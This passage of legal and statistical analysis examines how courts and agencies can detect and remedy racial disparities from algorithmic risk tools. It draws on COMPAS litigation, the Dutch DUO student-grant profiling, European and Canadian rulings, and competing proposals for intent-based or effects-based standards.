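Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a pooled analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration but rated more than half of the studies as seriously prone to bias.

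### Officials who use language models

These findings come from tools that produce a number or a short recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model in place of the Dane County judge, and its decisions were less accurate than his. That result is from 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Because the model decided alone, the result also cannot show how a judge responds to a model's advice.

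The three quantities are harder to separate when the software writes text. If a model summarises a case file without recommending anything, an auditor has no flag rate to compare and cannot count overrides. A judge can reject a score he finds implausible, but he can't correct for a mitigating fact that the summary left out unless he reads the file himself. The third quantity can still be measured. A court could randomly give its judges a model's summary in some cases and a clerk's in others, then compare the decisions by race. An experimenter could also write a defendant's letter in two dialects, have a model summarise each version, and give several judges the same invented case, some with one summary and some with the other. A gap between their decisions would measure the combined effect of dialect on the summary and of the summary on the judge.

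### What records would let a court infer

The easiest evidence to collect is a log of what each official saw and then did. Suppose a log shows the following for the running example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained after a flag | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Detained without a flag | 300 of 3,000 (10%) | 300 of 4,000 (7.5%) |
| All detained | 1,800 of 5,000 (36%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) |

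If the judges had treated group A's flagged and unflagged members as they treated group B's, they would have detained 1,625 people in group A, or 32.5%. So 12.5 points of the 16-point gap are associated with the difference in flags, and 3.5 points with the judges' harsher response to group A. An agency would then have a specific disparity of 3.5 points to explain, and it might do so with lawful facts that the tool doesn't consider. The log can't show that the flags caused the other 12.5 points, because the judges might have detained the same people without the flags.

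To be useful, a log has to record the score or text that the official saw, the version of the tool, the final decision and the reason for any override. Kentucky's records did not show whether judges had looked at a defendant's risk level before the 2011 law, so Albright had to estimate indirectly that they had done so in about 81% of cases. Logs would also let an expert repeat the Virginia comparison around any cut-off, separately for each racial group, without an experiment. That comparison isolates the effect of the label, but only for people near the cut-off.

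A staggered roll-out gives a broader answer. If a state introduces a tool in ten counties one at a time, the counties still waiting serve as a baseline for those that have started. The order should be random, or at least unrelated to how the counties' detention rates were already changing. If the counties keenest on reform go first, the effect of their enthusiasm will be mistaken for an effect of the tool. A new bail law is less of a problem if it takes effect in all ten counties on the same day.

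Randomising case by case whether the official gets the tool, as Dane County did, needs the fewest assumptions. Defendants may reasonably object to being part of an experiment, but giving every official an untested tool on the same day exposes more people to it and teaches the agency less. If judges in different courtrooms handle the cases with and without the tool, no judge can carry lessons from one group to the other, but the trial then needs enough judges for their personal habits to average out.

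With a large enough trial of the tool, a court could find whether it widened or narrowed a gap between groups where and when the trial ran, and by how much. The court usually could not tell which defendants the judge would have released without seeing the tool's flag, so the evidence better supports an order to change or withdraw the tool than a claim to undo one person's detention.

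## Who has to produce the statistics

The agency that runs a tool holds the logs and trial results that could show its effect, while a person who objects to a score usually has only their own file. Any standard that begins with group statistics therefore depends on who must collect the figures and who must hand them over.

### Evidence before disclosure

In April 1992 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged a group of Black men with conspiring to sell crack cocaine and with firearms offences. The men said prosecutors had singled them out by race, and asked to see the government's records. Their main evidence was a list of the 24 similar drug cases that the federal public defender's office had closed in 1991, in which every defendant was Black. The trial judge ordered the government to list three years of comparable cases with each defendant's race and to explain how it chose whom to charge.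 The government refused, and the judge dismissed the charges.

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that defendants must make a "credible showing" that prosecutors declined to charge similarly situated people of another race before they can see the records. The list named no such people. The Court reasoned that disclosure would take up prosecutors' time and might reveal their strategy. It thought such a showing was possible, because the men could have looked for non-Black dealers whom California had prosecuted and whom federal officers knew about but had not pursued. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the figures were disturbing enough to require some response from the prosecutors.

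How much the 24 cases prove depends on the comparison group, as in *Hazelwood*. The Court pointed out that more than 90% of the people sentenced in federal court for crack trafficking in 1994 were Black. If 90% of the people prosecutors could have charged were Black, all 24 defendants would be Black about 8% of the time. If, as a drug treatment worker had told one of the defence lawyers, there were equal numbers of white and minority dealers, the chance would be about one in 17 million. But the Court's 90% counts only people whom federal prosecutors had already chosen to charge, so it could be that high because they were passing over white dealers. The government's files were the best place to find the right figure.

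The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule again in *United States v. Bass* (2002), reversing a disclosure order in a death penalty case because national charging statistics did not show how prosecutors had charged similarly situated defendants.

*Armstrong* concerns prosecutors, so it would most directly affect a claim about software that suggests charges. A similar rule for other tools would be harsher than *Armstrong*, because the defendants in that case could at least search state court records, while no public record lists the people a benefits agency's model did not flag. The Court's argument about the burden of disclosure is also weaker for software, since an agency that records race can count flags by race with one database query. California's Racial Justice Act, which requires only a plausible factual basis before disclosure, is a better fit.

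### Trade secrets

In ordinary civil cases, claimants can demand any relevant evidence, including from companies that are not parties to the case. The usual obstacle is that the vendor regards its formula as a trade secret. Loomis never saw how COMPAS weighted his answers, but a group of New York prisoners obtained more information about the tool.

Prisoners serving life sentences for crimes they had committed as minors sued the state parole board in 2018. They alleged that COMPAS, whose scores the board must consider, sometimes counts youth against a person. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13 and still had a high score for violent felony risk at 26. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, had confirmed that age was an input but had not disclosed how much it counted. In February 2021 the court ordered the company to produce the regression models behind two of its scales and the data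 on past offenders that it had used to build them.

Northpointe then tried to keep the material from the prisoners' expert, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin had said publicly that the company should be put out of business, and Northpointe argued that giving her access would threaten its "very existence". In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy let Rudin see the material. McCarthy reasoned that a critic is not a competitor, that Rudin had sworn to obey the confidentiality orders, and that the prisoners' lawyers could not understand the material without her.

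Under the order, Rudin could have the material only on paper, could not copy, scan or "manipulate" it, and could not use it in other work. The prisoners could not see it at all. An expert can read a regression formula on paper and work out by hand how many points a younger age adds. She can do much less with a printed dataset of thousands of offenders, because testing whether the model fits young people requires loading the data into a computer. Courts in patent cases also often order companies to disclose source code under confidentiality orders. But this order came more than three years after the lawsuit began, and it helped only people with lawyers. The prisoners' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022) still alleged that parole applicants could not inspect or challenge how COMPAS calculated their scores.

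The formula matters less for a claim about racial effects than it did in *Flores*, where the claim is about age and the right to a meaningful parole hearing. A claimant who wants to show that a tool flags her group more often needs data on scores, outcomes and race, and the agency holds whatever records of those exist. To run a counterfactual test or search for a less discriminatory alternative, she needs the working software.

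### Statistics that shift the burden

European courts respond to the same imbalance by requiring less evidence from the claimant. *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the leading case in the European Court of Human Rights, concerned 18 Roma children in Ostrava whom the authorities had placed in special schools for children with mental deficiencies, which taught a more basic curriculum. The law did not mention ethnicity, and head teachers made the placements after psychological tests and with the parents' consent. The state had no official figures on pupils' ethnicity, so the applicants' side sent questionnaires to the heads of 8 special schools and 69 primary schools.

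| Ostrava, 1999 | Roma pupils | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| In special schools | 762 | 598 |
| In primary schools | 754 | 32,618 |
| Share in special schools | 50.3% | 1.8% |

Roma children were almost 28 times as likely as other children to be in a special school. The government objected that the figures reflected only head teachers' opinions. The judges accepted that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but noted that the government had produced no others and that international bodies had reported the same pattern.

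The size of the gap supports them. Suppose a third of the pupils whom special-school heads called Roma were not Roma, and primary-school heads missed two of every three Roma pupils. Both assumptions favour the government, but Roma children would still have been about seven times as likely as other children to be in a special school.

The court held that statistics which appear "reliable and significant" on critical examination are enough for a prima facie case of indirect discrimination. The government must then show that objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin caused the difference. The Czech government relied on the tests and the parents' consent. The court doubted that the tests allowed for the children's background, and thought that the parents had not known enough to make an informed choice. It also held that no parent could waive a child's right not to suffer racial discrimination.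 The judges found that the practice harmed Roma children as a group and inferred that the applicants, as members of that group, had suffered the same treatment, so they did not examine the 18 cases one by one. The US Supreme Court refused to make that inference from group to individual in McCleskey's case.

The judges drew on the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which has a similar rule for national courts. The directive covers employment, education, housing, social protection and services. Member states need not apply the shifted burden of proof in criminal procedures, so in Europe, as in the United States, the rules that help claimants most are weakest in criminal justice.

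Claimants can sometimes do without the agency's records. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, cite a 2012 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on Spanish pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers. National figures showed that more than 80% of those workers were women, and this was enough to show an effect on women. A claimant who knows a tool's inputs can do the same by finding out who has the characteristic it penalises.

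### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Netherlands pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays it, used a risk profile to decide whom to check for fraud. The profile gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. Staff chose whom to investigate from the ranked lists, and contractors visited those students' homes. DUO could reclaim the money and impose a fine.

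Nobody outside DUO had figures on which students it was checking. In 2023 journalists asked 70 lawyers about their clients, and 32 replied. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports that 367 of the 376 students whom those lawyers had defended in court had a migration background. This is poor evidence of whom DUO checked, because fewer than half of the lawyers replied and few of the checked students went to court, but it was enough to raise the question of discrimination. According to DutchNews.nl (2023), a DUO spokesman answered that the agency did not know students' backgrounds, did not select on them, and had carried out no official evaluation of its fraud strategy since 2012. The minister stopped the selection process immediately.

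Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains that the first official inquiries had to rely on surnames and estimates. In March 2024 the minister concluded from an inquiry by the accountants PwC that the checks had discriminated indirectly, and apologised. Two months later the national statistics office supplied group-level figures on students' origins. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms, compares students of non-European background with students of Dutch origin in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), using 2014 data on 248,650 grant recipients.

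| Stage | Non-European rate ÷ Dutch-origin rate |
|---|---|
| The profile rated the student high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff picked the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
| The same, among students rated high risk | 5.5 |
| The same, among students rated low risk | 1.8 |
| A home visit found no misuse | 3.0 |

The staff added more to the disparity than the profile did, so an audit of the scores alone would have found a ratio of 2, while the ratio in selections was 6. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Some of the gap may come from the staff's instructions, which excluded student houses from visits and treated living with relatives as a reason to visit.

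The last row contains a possible defence. If nearly everyone whom staff picked received a visit, the ratios of 6.2 and 3.0 imply that visits to students of non-European background found misuse more often than visits to other students. By Becker's outcome test, this would be evidence against the claim that DUO applied a lower threshold for suspecting those students. But the inspectors may have been quicker to find misuse where they expected it, and Algorithm Audit could not check that. DUO's random samples were also too small to show whether misuse differed by background.

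The state could not justify the profile itself. The education minister told parliament in *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024) that random samples from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and education level had too little predictive value. Distance had some, but only in certain bands and for students in higher education. DataGuidance reports that the data protection authority also found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense".

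In October 2024 a court in Overijssel excluded the evidence from one student's home visit because discriminatory selection had led to it, and annulled DUO's decision. The minister expected the same result in about 80 pending cases. He decided to reverse every fine and repayment order resulting from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023, for an estimated 10,000 students, whether or not they had sued. He acknowledged that this would also compensate some who had cheated. The state set aside €61 million, or about €6,100 per student. Students did not have to show that a fair process would not have selected them, which would have been as impossible for them as it was for McCleskey.

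Since 2023 DUO has picked students for checks at random, leaving out some vulnerable groups. Random checks probably catch fewer cheats per visit than a good profile would, but they produce the data a good profile needs, because they record outcomes for all kinds of students, not only those the agency already suspected. In June 2026 a state commission on racism urged the government to stop profiling people with data altogether, according to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude*.

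European law on indirect discrimination was in force throughout those eleven years, but a student who received a visit in 2015 had no statistics to shift the burden of proof. The rule in *D.H.* helps claimants only if someone has already compiled the statistics.

### When failing to test is the breach

Another approach makes the agency responsible for producing the statistics. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, so nobody knew whether they were accurate for him. His constitutional equality claim failed because the record did not show that the tools overstated the risk of Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment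 of them.

Ewert won on a more modest ground, a Canadian statute that requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate, up to date and complete. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous people, but kept using them without finding out whether they did. An appeals court had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave false results. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that he did not have to prove this, because the service had breached the statute by failing to investigate.

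This puts the work on a national prison service, which, unlike a prisoner, can assemble enough records. If the reoffending rates of Indigenous and other high-scoring prisoners were 40% and 50%, in either order, a study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in 2020, in a case about live facial recognition. South Wales Police had used cameras in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected. He did not prove that the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. His expert could not check because the vendor kept its training data confidential. The force offered its record of the people the system had matched, but the system deleted everyone else's faces almost at once, so nobody knew how many women or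 Black people it had scanned, and error rates could not be calculated without those totals.

British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court held that the force had breached this duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through an independent check, that the software had no unacceptable bias. The judges thought the vendor's wish for secrecy was understandable but did not release the police from their duty. A force dealing with such a vendor can ask for test results before it buys the software.

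These rulings offer the person affected less than *D.H.* does. Ewert received a declaration, but his scores were not automatically set aside. Neither court decided how large a study must be, or what gap between groups would oblige an agency to stop using a tool. An agency that runs a weak study in good faith might satisfy either duty. But a claimant can prove the breach at the start of the case, without an expert, by asking whether any test exists. If the agency does test, the next claimant can use the results.

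### Agencies that hold no race data

DUO's spokesman was probably right that the agency did not know students' backgrounds. EU data protection law restricts processing data on ethnicity, religion and health, though not on age or sex, and many European agencies hold no data on race. American agencies more often hold such data, but private companies may lack demographic data, so Workday can reply that its data contain no ages.

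An auditor who lacks the data can guess each person's group from a surname or a neighbourhood. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. In the running example, the tool flags 40% of group A and 20% of group B. If a fifth of the people the auditor puts in each group belong to the other one, she will find flag rates of 36% and 24%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. If she knows how often her guesses are right, she can correct the gap by dividing the 12 points by 0.6, the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones. The correction fails if the mistakes are related to the flags, for example if the method mostly recognises members of group A who live in heavily policed areas.

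Something like this may have happened in the Dutch inquiries. The minister wrote that the figures from the statistics office suggested a stronger distortion than PwC had found, although the two studies used different methods.

The statistics office avoided guessing by matching the students to its records of where they and their parents were born. It returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, for groups of more than ten people, so DUO never learned any student's background. This method works only where a register holds the relevant fact. Country of birth is also not the same as race, so a Black student whose grandparents migrated counts as Dutch in these tables.

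Holstege and colleagues tried to do without such data. Their program repeatedly splits people into clusters that differ as much as possible in how often the tool rated them high risk, then tests on fresh data whether the most affected cluster differs from the rest. In DUO's records, it found a cluster with more vocational students and more students living near their parents, which matched the group that the official figures showed to be worse off. But the profile gave points for those traits, so this result is not surprising. The link to migration background came from the statistics office. The method is more useful for a tool with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can see in advance which combinations it penalises. A person still has to recognise who is in the cluster.

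The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, permits some processing of sensitive data that data protection law restricts. Providers, meaning the companies or agencies that develop a high-risk system, may use such data to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. They must keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Those limits protect privacy, but a claimant who sues two years later may find that the evidence no longer exists, so an agency should at least keep the group totals. The Act permits this use of the data but does not require it, and an agency that has never recorded ethnicity would still have to obtain that information, which people may decline to give.

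### Duties to test in the EU and Colorado

The AI Act classifies many decision aids as high-risk, including systems that police, courts and benefits agencies use to assess people. Their providers must examine training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Many public bodies must assess the risks to fundamental rights before they use such a system. Bodies that enforce equality law can demand a system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask for a test of the system. These duties come close to making the rulings in *Ewert* and *Bridges* a general rule.

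As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems of this kind and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act's requirements might not have covered the Dutch profile even if they had been in force. The minister's letter of March 2024, published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, describes the system as a set of fixed rules that did not learn and used no AI. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. For that reason, it seems doubtful that the Act prohibits such profiling, though Holstege and colleagues list it among the laws that do. The duty in *Ewert* has no such gap, because it applies to any information the prison service uses.

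Colorado went further than any other American state, but replaced its law before it took effect. The 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful effects as well as unlawful treatment. Users would also have had to assess their systems every year. Legislators first moved the starting date from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law gives people notice that software is helping to decide about them, an explanation of an adverse result, and a chance to correct errors and ask for human review. It drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments, so it does not require anyone to find out how the software treats different groups.

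### Cost, privacy and weak audits

Agencies object that testing is expensive, and for some it is. A rural county with a few dozen bail cases a year would learn almost nothing from its own data, so it makes more sense to give the duty to the state or the vendor, which can combine data from many counties. The objection is hard to accept from an agency the size of DUO, which scored more than 350,000 students. Checking its three criteria against its own random samples would have cost a small fraction of €61 million.

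The privacy objection is more serious. People have good reasons to distrust a government that records ethnicity, especially in the Netherlands, where the German occupiers used population registers to find Jews. Data that an agency collects to detect discrimination can also be used to discriminate. But the Dutch checks show that the state can measure a disparity without telling the agency who belongs to which group. A country without such registers could run a voluntary survey, though the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

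Critics worry that audits certify very little. New York City has required independent audits of hiring software since 2023. The auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates by sex and race, and the employer publishes it, but the rules set no minimum. An employer that publishes the ratio can therefore comply even if its tool selects one group half as often as another. Holstege and colleagues add that auditors often lack access to data, disagree about which measure to use, and in many places don't have to publish their reports.

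An agency can also pass an audit by testing too few people, because even a 20-point gap may not be statistically significant in 50 cases. A duty to test is more useful if the agency must state the smallest gap its test could reliably have detected and publish the counts for each group, so that others can redo the calculation. When an agency has kept no usable records, a court could accept the claimant's imperfect figures as enough for a prima facie case, as the judges in *D.H.* did with the head teachers' answers.

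## Rival proposals for the governing standard

Even if an agency tests its tool properly and publishes the counts for each group, a court still needs a rule to decide which results make the tool unlawful. Lawyers and economists have proposed several, and they disagree partly about evidence and partly about the purpose of equality law.

### Intent only

The argument for an intent standard has two premises. The first is that equality law forbids officials to sort individuals by race, whatever their reason. The second is that an organisation that must answer for unequal results will track its results by race and change its decisions because of them. If both are true, a rule against unequal effects produces the conduct that equality law forbids. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case, that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales", and he expected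 a "war" between those rules and equal protection.

Rosenow (2022), in *Heightened Equal-Protection Scrutiny Applies to the Disparate-Impact Doctrine*, argues that courts should review the doctrine as strictly as they review official acts that treat people differently by race or sex. A proposed federal privacy law would have required developers to evaluate their algorithms for harm, including disparate impact. The Volokh Conspiracy predicts that developers would have complied by building in hidden quotas. The site would allow adjustments based on identity only as a last resort, where actual discrimination has provably distorted the results, and never where a more accurate algorithm would solve the problem.

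Federal agencies are moving the same way. In June 2026 the Transportation Department followed the Justice Department in repealing its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money.

The main difficulty for this position is that a tool can sort by race without using race as an input. Suppose police rearrest 40% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants in every part of a city. One postcode is 80% Black, and the rest of the city is 20% Black. A tool that uses postcodes but not race will estimate a 38% risk in that postcode and 32% elsewhere, and the 6-point gap arises only because postcode stands in for race.

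Yang and Dobbie (2020) propose a way to remove such proxy effects. The developer includes race when estimating the weights, so the model attributes the difference to race and gives the postcode no weight. The tool then scores everyone as if they had the same race. In the example, people in both areas get a score of 35% if half of all defendants are Black. Using bail data from New York City, Yang and Dobbie found that the method would detain substantially fewer Black defendants than common algorithms. They argue that it respects equal protection because nobody's own race affects their score.

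A defender of the intent standard can reply that the developer still used race to change how the results differ by race. The question is then whether it is discrimination to consider race while designing a rule that ignores race when applied to a person. *Ricci* doesn't settle this. As *The War between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection* explains, the Court let an employer treat people differently by race only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court left open whether even that would satisfy the Constitution.

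The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Conclusion* responds to the worry about quotas by noting that the doctrine requires only reasonable changes consistent with legitimate business needs. That describes the law correctly, but the incentive argument behind that worry is about what cautious employers do to avoid being sued. The argument needs evidence of how employers respond to effects rules, which a prediction about developers does not provide.

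### Unjustified effects

Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, thinks that constitutional law offers almost no useful guidance on software. He would ask whether a criminal justice tool harms a racial minority more than it benefits it. He reasons that heavy policing and imprisonment keep Black Americans in a lower social position, because the harm spreads to families and neighbours. One in four Black children has a parent imprisoned at some point, and parental imprisonment is associated with a 49% increase in infant mortality that has no parallel among white families. These harms occur whether or not the prisoner was dangerous, so Huq rejects false positive rates as a measure of racial equity. He also assumes that most crime occurs within racial groups, so the people harmed by detention also gain most of the safety.

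His test implies a cut-off, as an invented example shows. Suppose detaining someone does 10 units of harm through lost freedom, lost earnings and the use of jail space, and preventing a minor crime does 20 units of good. Detention is then worthwhile if the risk of such a crime is above 50%. Suppose detention also does 4 units of harm to the person's family and neighbourhood if he is Black, and 1 if he is white.

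| | Break-even risk, Black defendants | Break-even risk, white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Minor crime, worth 20 to prevent | 70% | 55% |
| Serious crime, worth 200 to prevent | 7% | 5.5% |

Huq accepts a single cut-off for serious crimes, because the wider harms are small by comparison, but would set a higher cut-off for Black defendants for minor crimes.

Unlike ordinary disparate impact, Huq's test ignores benefits to anyone outside the burdened group. A county could not justify a net loss to its Black residents by pointing to safer streets in white neighbourhoods. The test also needs data on the harm detention does, which governments have not collected, and Huq concedes that separate cut-offs by race would be in "serious constitutional jeopardy". He suggests that a cut-off based on social and economic position might achieve much the same result. In the example, a county could also use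 a 70% cut-off for everyone. It would then detain no Black defendant at a net loss to Black residents, but it would release white defendants with risks between 55% and 70% whom it had good reason to detain. Either way, somebody must decide how much a month of freedom is worth compared with a burglary. Legislators are better placed than judges to decide this, and Huq addresses his proposal to legislators, local officials and designers.

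Barnes and Chemerinsky would leave the question to the courts. They hope the Supreme Court will one day accept statistically significant evidence of racial impact as sufficient proof of an equal protection violation. They argue that the Court has treated social science inconsistently. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it cited studies of how segregation harmed Black children psychologically, without examining the studies' methods. Barnes and Chemerinsky consider that evidence weaker than the Baldus study.

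With millions of decisions, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so if significance were enough, large agencies would violate the Constitution almost automatically. Barnes and Chemerinsky partly address this problem by asking appeals courts to develop consistent standards for distinguishing strong studies from weak ones. The evidence they had in mind was also a regression with many controls, not a raw gap. But their proposal sets no minimum size for the disparity, and they acknowledge that the Court is unlikely to adopt their view soon. *Beyond More Accurate Algorithms* applies Barnes's ideas to biased risk scores but retains a modified intent requirement.

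### Statistics that demand an answer

On a more modest view, group statistics would oblige the agency to explain itself but would not prove discrimination. The European judges in *D.H.* took this approach for the Roma children, and Brenner and colleagues proposed something similar for risk scores. Zatz (2016) argues that disparate impact law, like the rest of employment discrimination law, protects individuals from harm because of their race, sex or other status, and that a comparison of groups is evidence that some of them have suffered it. If an employer's tool rejects 40 of 100 Black applicants and 20 of 100 white applicants who are equally qualified, about 20 Black applicants were rejected because of race or something correlated with it. The figures can't identify them, but the employer can look for them in its files.

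The objection to treating a large gap as proof of discrimination is that many justified tools also produce one, because the groups differ in the risk the tool predicts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tools burden a group without justification, and that 90 of those 100 fail the four-fifths rule, as do 450 of the 900 justified tools. Only 90 of the 540 failing tools would be unjustified, so a court that found discrimination from the ratio alone would be wrong five times out of six. If failing the rule were only a reason to ask questions, 90 of the 100 unjustified tools would still be questioned, and the agencies using the 460 tools that pass would not have to answer.

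Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it costs the agency to answer. An agency with good records can compare people of equal risk fairly cheaply, but one facing a long trial may drop a good tool. It also depends on what the agency must prove. If agencies only have to state a lawful reason, nearly all of them will say that their tool predicts reoffending. If they must persuade the court, an agency that never checked its tool will lose, which gives agencies a reason to check before anyone sues.

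### Inspecting the tool

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination can be easier to prove when decisions involve software than when people make them alone. A manager may not know why he preferred one applicant, and can lie about it, whereas a developer makes a few choices that can leave records: which outcome to predict, which data to use, and how to train the model, including which candidate version to keep. They would require developers to keep those records so that courts could examine the choices.

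An expert could then change one choice at a time. Suppose she does this for the tool in the running example.

| Version of the tool | Gap in flag rates |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 points |
| Predicts violent crime instead of any arrest | 14 points |
| Also uses employment and treatment records that the developer left out | 11 points |
| Also replaced by the equally accurate candidate with the smallest gap | 9 points |

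The developer's choices account for 11 of the 20 points. Kleinberg and his co-authors attribute what remains after such changes to disadvantages outside the algorithm. The expert should be cautious about how much of the fall she credits to each step, because she might have credited more to the choice of candidate if she had changed that first.

Inspection shows which choices were made but cannot by itself show which were wrong. Predicting only violent crime narrows the gap, but a county may reasonably care about missed court dates too. Still, the county would have to defend its choice of outcome openly, and Mayson thinks the argument should be about that choice.

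Language models fit this proposal less well. A court that buys a general-purpose model does not choose its training data or objective, and the vendor may refuse to disclose them. An expert can still vary the court's own choices of model, instructions and parts of the case file to include.

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, also think that software helps claimants, but their proposal relies more on a tool's results than on its construction. They argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than the people it was written for, because an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, an expert can rerun it, and it is a single process without a person's mixed motives. They say an algorithm would be the kind of common practice that the claimants had not shown in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). The Supreme Court rejected that class action, which covered about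 1.5 million women, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion and the claimants had not identified a common way of making them.

Kim and Eisler explain the shortage of successful lawsuits by a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, and they never see how it treated other people. Three reforms would help without changing what counts as discrimination:

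- letting testers send software invented applications and sue over the results, as testers of housing discrimination already can;
- making employers, lenders and landlords report outcomes by protected group;
- giving regulators a right to aggregate results, though not to source code.

One of their examples is the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants. An applicant discovered this by resubmitting the same application with a later date of birth. The EEOC settled the case for $365,000.

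Their account makes software sound more uniform than it often is. Workday's main defence is that each customer configures its features differently. A vendor may also retrain a model between one applicant and the next. In courts, the officials who read the scores add further variation, as Kentucky's judges did. Kim and Eisler answer the objection that language models give varying answers by noting that a model's overall pattern stays stable across many runs, but that helps only while the model and its settings stay the same.

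Brookings views existing law less favourably, calling it a patchwork that is not up to the task. Each view is right about a different part of the law. For hiring, the statute is adequate but the data are missing. No federal statute lets a defendant challenge a bail score for its effects, even with better data. States can fill such gaps, as California did for sentencing, and Illinois already prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating.

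### Whether the Constitution permits an effects standard

Each of these proposals except the intent standard requires someone to examine results by race. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) warn that the Supreme Court may forbid this. They distinguish between a tool that produces unequal results, a tool that relies on proxies for race, and a person who notices the inequality and tries to reduce it. Only the last involves a person considering race, so a colour-blind reading of the Constitution could forbid efforts to reduce a disparity while allowing the disparity itself.

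Their example is an employer that finds that its screening model selects white applicants far more often than Black ones, and retrains it on reweighted data. Under the reasoning in *Ricci*, a court could treat the retraining as discrimination. They see *Callais* as a further warning. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction to consider racial effects, so effects rules with weaker foundations may fare no better. The Court could strike those rules down or, as it did with section 2, reinterpret them to require evidence of intent.

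Other scholars disagree. Banks and colleagues cite Pauline Kim's argument that correcting a model with race in mind does not classify anyone by race. By their account, Primus concluded in *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact* (2003) that equal protection does not forbid effects standards. Banks and colleagues also accept that *Ricci* might be read narrowly, because New Haven acted after firefighters had spent months preparing for the exam. That reading would protect a developer who compares models before release.

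The risk therefore depends on the repair. Separate cut-offs by race are almost certainly unlawful. Dropping a useless input or choosing a better outcome to predict applies one rule to everyone, and courts have generally tolerated that even when reducing a disparity was part of the reason. Some justices would be stricter. In 2024, Justice Samuel Alito argued in a dissent that a neutral school admissions policy can be intentional discrimination if officials adopted it to change the school's racial composition. The Court has not accepted that view. If it did, the ruling would also bind states, so California and Illinois could not avoid it as they can avoid an executive order.

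### Matching the standard to the remedy

A court might order an agency to disclose records, suspend or repair a tool, reopen a case, or pay damages, and some of these orders would do more harm than others if mistaken. Yet much of the disagreement assumes that one standard must serve every purpose.

If acting wrongly does harm *C* and wrongly refusing to act does harm *M*, a court should act when the probability of discrimination exceeds *C*/(*C* + *M*). An unnecessary database query might do 1 unit of harm, and leaving a discriminatory tool undetected might do 19. Disclosure is then justified when the probability is above 5%. If a wrongful award of damages does as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but it is fairly clear that disclosure should need the least proof, as it does under California's Racial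 Justice Act. An unexplained gap or an agency's failure to test should be enough to justify it.

Deciding whether to suspend a tool requires comparing it with officials working without it, while deciding whether to repair it requires comparing it with a better tool. Proof of anyone's motive adds little to either decision.

*McCleskey* causes the most trouble when someone tries to reopen an individual case. *Constitutional Risks to Equal Protection in the Criminal Justice System* notes that the Supreme Court has historically required proof of particularised harm for an equal protection violation. Employment law has a more flexible method. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government proved that a trucking company had a practice of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its best driving jobs. The Court held that workers who had applied for those jobs could then be presumed victims,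 and the company had to show a lawful reason for rejecting each one.

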